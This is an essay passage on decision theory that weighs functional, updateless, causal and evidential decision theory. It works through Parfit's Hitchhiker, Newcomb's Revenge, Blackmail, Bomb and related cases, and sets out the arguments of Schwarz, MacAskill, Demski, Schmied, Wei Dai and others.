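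This advice is consistent but awkward to follow. If the hitchhiker stops at the cash machine to ask which act is right, global CDT implies that she should keep the money, and a driver who foresees her asking will leave her behind. The right disposition must therefore include not asking, or not acting on the answer. MacAskill accepts something similar in ethics. He thinks that people who keep promises without weighing the consequences will often do more good than people who weigh them every time.

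### Theories that recommend their own replacement

Demski replies to MacAskill that separating acts from dispositions clarifies the argument for FDT without blocking it. In many of the cases at issue, if agents could choose which decision procedure to use in later problems, a CDT or EDT agent would choose FDT, and an FDT agent would keep it. Demski thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best actions.

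Yudkowsky and Soares qualify the point about CDT. A CDT agent who could rewrite herself would give up CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way, so the theory she chose would not quite be FDT. They add that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way.

Parfit had a quick argument against drawing conclusions from such facts. Suppose the theory that one should always do what is best for oneself implies that one should come to believe that keeping costly promises is rational. Either the theory is true, in which case the new belief is false, or it is not true, in which case its support for that belief is worthless. The same argument applies to CDT and paying the driver. Demski can answer that he treats self-endorsement as a test the correct theory must pass, and CDT fails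 it, so his argument doesn't rely on CDT's authority. Parfit would reject the test. On his account, the self-interest theory gives each person one aim, that his life go as well as possible for him, and being rational is not as such a further aim. The theory could therefore be true and still imply that people should stop believing it. The two positions disagree about what a theory of rational choice is for, so adding detail to the hitchhiker case won't settle the dispute.

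In July 2026, Elias Schmied proposed a way around the dispute in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. He suggests conceding the word "rational" to the critics and asks readers to make a "great commitment", once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. At the cash machine, someone who has made this commitment still thinks that paying is irrational, but she pays out of something like loyalty to her past self. Schmied says that commitment theory gives the same practical recommendations as FDT without requiring anyone to call strange acts rational.

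He prefers this to global CDT partly because of Nesov's deterministic coin. Once the agent updates on learning that the coin landed tails, heads has probability zero, so the $10,000 no longer counts in evaluating either her dispositions or her acts. MacAskill could accept this result, since he shows no sign of wanting to pay Omega.

Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, but Schwarz had already given a reason to doubt this. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from the demon, but habitual one-boxers leave with $1,000 and habitual two-boxers with $1,001,000. Schwarz argues that one can't say which disposition earns more without knowing which predictors one is likely to meet.

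Commenters on Nesov's post had imagined a similar figure, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With Nesov's amounts, an agent who will meet either Omega or No-mega should be a payer only if the chance of No-mega is below about 33%. An updateless agent can take this into account because her prior covers No-mega too. So can an agent who commits to do "whatever it would have been good" to precommit to, but her commitment is safe only because it doesn't specify what she must do. Even the hitchhiker's reason to pay depends on her believing that drivers who reward payers are more common than drivers who reward cheats. She has every reason to believe this, but the logic of commitment doesn't guarantee it.

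Wei Dai objected to the proposal in the comments. He thinks getting the meaning of "rational" right matters more than making particular recommendations easier to accept. He sees no sense in conceding that we should force our future selves to be irrational before ruling out a more elegant account, on which we simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments, and that he had offered this framing mainly to start conversations. He doesn't hold that view himself. He thinks FDT's defenders are closer to the truth, and that justifying their verdicts unavoidably involves metaphysics.

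His commitment theory also gives no reason to pay to a hitchhiker who never made the commitment. If the driver misreads her and takes her to the city anyway, she has no past commitment to be loyal to, but UDT and FDT still imply that she should pay.

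## Whether updateless agents do better, and the cases of known loss

Yudkowsky and Soares favor FDT mainly because of its results. Its followers usually get out of the desert, while followers of CDT and EDT usually don't. They add that even a defender of CDT should be glad to hear that his daughter follows FDT. They argue that it would be strange if we had to hide the correct theory of rationality from our children for their own good.

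Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, builds a general account of rationality on this thought. He holds that a rational way of deciding reliably gets people what they value, given what they believe. He treats cases like the hitchhiker's as Newcomb's problem with the box already open, and he recommends the plan with the highest expected value at the start rather than the act with the highest expected value now. He predicts that, given enough time and variety of circumstances, people will move towards such norms, because those who follow other norms keep getting hurt.

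### Which agents to count

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that it isn't clear that FDT agents do better, because the answer depends on how we measure success. He doesn't discuss the hitchhiker there, but we can apply his point to the thousand travellers from earlier. Payers do far better than refusers on average across all thousand, but refusers do better on average among the 500 who reach the city, and both calculations are correct.

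Schwarz prefers the second kind of comparison. He thinks a good test of a theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits that he can't prove his test is the better one. He also grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, which is what an engineer would care about if she wanted to build an agent that gets the most utility over its lifetime.

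But even the engineer would have to know the agent's environment. If someone gave FDT agents a choice between bad and worse options and gave CDT agents excellent ones, she would be wise not to build an FDT agent. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill likewise says he would want the daughter to follow any theory other than FDT in a world where people burn its followers at the stake. He adds that the best procedure for a real person would be a collection of rough rules that doesn't look like CDT, EDT or FDT, since nobody can calculate expected utilities all day.

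Demski answers that UDT's success can be measured precisely by the expected utility of a policy under the prior that defines the problem. UDT does best by this measure in problems with one player and no uncertainty about logic. But UDT is the instruction to maximise that expected utility, so its success won't persuade anyone who thinks a hitchhiker in the city should use her current probabilities.

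### Procreation and fair problems

Schwarz also describes a case, Procreation, in which following FDT leads to a worse life. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, his father would probably have done so and the man would not exist, which he considers worse than being miserable. FDT therefore implies he should have the child. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and is much happier.

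A defender of FDT can object that this comparison gives both men a father who followed FDT. If each man's father had followed the same theory as his son, the CDT agent would probably never have been born. But Schwarz's underlying complaint is that nobody's way of making decisions determines what theory his father followed. When FDT agents evaluate an act, they count the effects of other people following FDT as well as the effects of their own dispositions. The hitchhiker's reason to pay doesn't have this problem, because the driver looks only at her face.

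Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every problem. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who makes only those followers rich. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Parfit's Hitchhiker is fair in this sense, since the driver doesn't care how a passenger reaches the decision to pay. Newcomb's Revenge is unfair, because its demon rewards people for what they would do in a different problem.

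Schwarz sees no difference in fairness between that demon and Newcomb's, since each gives a million dollars to people with a certain disposition. But in Newcomb's problem, someone gets the million by being disposed to take one box in that very problem, whereas nothing she is disposed to do in Newcomb's Revenge affects what the demon puts in the box.

A better objection, from Schwarz's review, is that "depends" is ambiguous. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist can say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. She could say the same about the hitchhiker, who can't control in the city what the driver saw in the desert. So we can't use fair problems to show that FDT is best unless we already accept something like FDT's account of dependence.

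Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. They describe a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses and others may win, even though the game responds only to what players do. Intuitively, we should compare the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in the same kind of game, played against a copy of the CDT agent. But they don't know how to find the matching problem in general, or whether one always exists. They also say they don't yet know what it would formally mean for a decision theory to be optimal.

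Demski prefers to defend UDT on single-player game trees, which offer a clear standard of fairness. Their payoffs depend only on chance and the player's moves, so a tree can't reward a player for following a particular theory. But game theorists often also require a strategy to be the best one from each later point in the game onwards. UDT drops this requirement, while CDT's advice, Demski says, amounts to keeping it. The tree alone therefore doesn't settle whether the hitchhiker should pay.

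In June 2026 the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the case against FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He argues that each theory wins by its own measure. FDT agents get the most utility that depends on their algorithm, while CDT agents get the most utility that they cause. He also thinks EDT agents get more utility on average than FDT agents when a lesion causes both smoking and bad health, because people who follow EDT smoke less and so tend to be healthier.

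That last example doesn't work. Yudkowsky and Soares had already pointed out that if everyone in a population follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. People who abstain because of EDT have the lesion as often as they would have anyway, and they miss out on smoking.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, defends the restriction to fair problems by arguing that critics who invent scenarios to defeat FDT would never hold any other way of making decisions to that standard. This is a good answer to examples involving imaginary tyrants, since we can invent such a tyrant to defeat any theory. It doesn't answer the objection that FDT's defenders use their own notion of dependence to decide which problems are fair.

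### An agent who cares about more than money

If paying is irrational, it is puzzling that agents who pay do so well. Schwarz grants that situations with this structure probably came up often in our evolutionary history, but he argues that evolution needn't have favoured the "irrational" choices, because it could have changed what people want instead of how they choose. A CDT agent will cooperate with her clone if she cares as much about the clone's prison sentence as about her own, and she will refuse to pay a blackmailer if she is too proud to give in. If he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

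A commenter brought up the hitchhiker on Schwarz's post about Newcomb's Revenge. Schwarz replied that real people care about integrity, morality and their reputation as well as money. A hitchhiker who would hate breaking her word more than losing $1,000 will pay under CDT, and the driver will see that she intends to.

This can't settle what the original hitchhiker should do, since by stipulation she has no such feelings. But it may explain why people are so confident that she should pay, if they find it hard to imagine not being honest themselves. It also weakens Greene's prediction, because if honest people prosper, that could be because they follow a better decision theory or because they want different things.

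### Blackmail

FDT's advice seems much less attractive in a case Schwarz calls Blackmail. An agent has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and he leaves people alone if he expects them to refuse. She knows she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't earn her a useful reputation.

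FDT implies that a blackmail victim should refuse, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who refuse. Schwarz calls this advice insane. "How is that even relevant?" he asks of the reason, since the threat has already arrived and the victim can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove the other wrong from neutral premises.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version with numbers. The blackmailer has a program that would publish information incriminating both the blackmailer and the agent, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it, so the blackmailer starts it only after predicting that the agent will pay.

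Suppose the blackmailer always recognises payers but sometimes mistakes a refuser for one. An agent who pays always loses $1,000, while an agent who refuses loses $1,000,000 whenever the blackmailer makes this mistake. Refusing is therefore better only if the mistake happens less than 0.1% of the time. At 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter. At 0.11%, it costs $1,100 and she pays. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110.) If the blackmailer asks for just $1, as in Schwarz's case, and ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is better only if he wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million.

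### Guaranteed Payoffs and Bomb

MacAskill turns Schwarz's complaint into a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of the outcome of each option should take the one with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle, and he gives a case, Bomb, in which FDT violates it.

The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, whose error rate was one in a trillion trillion, simulated the agent to find out which box she would choose. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and otherwise left Left empty. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so had put a bomb in Left. According to MacAskill, FDT implies that the agent should take Left.

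Suppose burning to death is as bad as losing B dollars. Under the prior, an agent who would take Left even after reading the note burns only if the predictor makes a mistake, so her expected loss is B/10^24 dollars. An agent who would take Right almost certainly loses $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless burning is worse than losing $10^26. If burning were as bad as the hitchhiker's death in the desert, which is valued at a loss of $1,000,000, the expected loss from taking Left would be $10^-18.

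An updateless agent can take Right if she thinks burning is worse than losing $10^26. But people who cross a road to save $100 accept a far greater risk of a horrible death, and MacAskill could always make the predictor more accurate.

Demski accepts that an updateless agent would take Left. He compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and says the bet no longer looks rational. He thinks Guaranteed Payoffs is fine if the certainty it requires is certainty under the prior. He also thinks anyone who describes a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. In Bomb, agents who would take Left almost never see a bomb.

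The agent in Bomb differs in an important way from a gambler who has lost and can't take back her bet, because the agent hasn't yet touched either box. The agent is more like a gambler who has lost but could still walk away without paying, and the case was meant to raise the question of whether she should pay anyway.

Wei Dai, commenting on the same post, asks what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb in Left, she takes Left, so a real agent who does see a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake. UDT then implies that the real agent should take Right, as intuition suggests. If the simulated agent sees a bomb too, the real agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. Suppose she cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because the simulation ends as soon as she chooses. If she is real, taking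 Left will kill her, so she should take Right.

Dai concedes that UDT can't give this answer. Its utility function ranks whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which of the people in it is "me". A UDT agent therefore has to care about her copies. Dai doesn't think this matters for designing an AI, but he thinks human values may well include this kind of selfishness. Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would have bound herself to take Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said she could answer that she never did bind herself, and he wasn't sure how to reply.

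Bentham's Bulldog rejects the idea that the agent might be the simulation, since we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and the agent knows that she is conscious. Schmied rewrote the case in July 2026 so that the question doesn't arise. In his version both boxes are transparent, and the predictor considered what the agent would do on seeing exactly this bomb, without necessarily simulating her. FDT still implies that she should take Left. Schmied imagines someone who has made his "great commitment" facing this choice. She cries, reaches for the other box, then takes Left and burns to death. He says it is an empirical question whether a real person could do this.

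Dai's concession doesn't affect the hitchhiker case. The driver reads her face without simulating her, so each history contains only one copy of her. A utility function over histories can therefore represent her selfishness.

### Paying the driver and taking Right

At the cash machine, the hitchhiker is certain what each option will bring, so Guaranteed Payoffs implies that she should keep her money. Anyone who thinks she should pay has to reject the principle, and so can't use it to argue against taking Left.

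The cases still differ, because the hitchhiker's policy has worked while the other two policies have failed. Someone who would pay the driver has a 99% chance of reaching the city. Someone who would take Left sees a bomb only if the predictor has made a one-in-10^24 mistake, and someone who would refuse the blackmailer receives a threat only if he has misjudged her.

Following the best policy except in situations that the policy makes very unlikely won't help. If the agent makes an exception for the bomb and takes Right, the predictor will foresee this and put a bomb in Left. She should then expect to see a bomb, so the exception no longer applies.

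A more promising rule is to carry out a policy only if doing so leaves you better off than you would probably have been with the alternative policy. Under this rule, the hitchhiker should pay, because she ends up alive and $1,000 poorer, and with a policy of refusing she would probably have died. In Bomb, the agent should take Right, because taking Left means burning to death, and with a policy of taking Right she would have lost only $100. The agent in Schwarz's blackmail case should also pay the dollar.

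This rule is consistent, but it has drawbacks. Blackmailers will threaten its followers because they can foresee that those followers will pay. In Bomb, its followers will almost always lose $100 to avoid a risk that they would have accepted beforehand. They also need a reason to compare their position with the one they would probably have been in. A CDT agent ignores that comparison, and an updateless agent instead compares whole policies under the prior.

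Bentham's Bulldog describes another case, in which following the rule means doing something few people would accept. A predictor puts everyone in the world to sleep and simulates each person to predict whether, thirty years after waking, they would painfully cut off their own leg for no benefit. It is right 99.9% of the time and wakes only the people it expects to do so. Let W be the value to the agent of waking and L the value of keeping the leg. Under the prior, the policy of cutting off the leg has an expected value of 0.999(W − L), and the policy of keeping it has an expected value of 0.001W. Cutting off the leg is therefore the better policy if waking is worth even slightly more than the leg.

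The agent wakes up and lives happily for thirty years, and then the time comes to cut off her leg. Like the hitchhiker, she has already received the benefit her policy was likely to bring. The rule implies that she should do it, because even then she would be better off than if she had never woken.

Someone who would pay the driver but keep her leg needs to point to another difference between the two cases. The hitchhiker promised to pay, and her payment goes to the person who saved her life, whereas the sleeper promised nothing and losing her leg helps nobody. But those are reasons for someone who cares about keeping her word or about the driver, and the hitchhiker in the thought experiment cares about neither.
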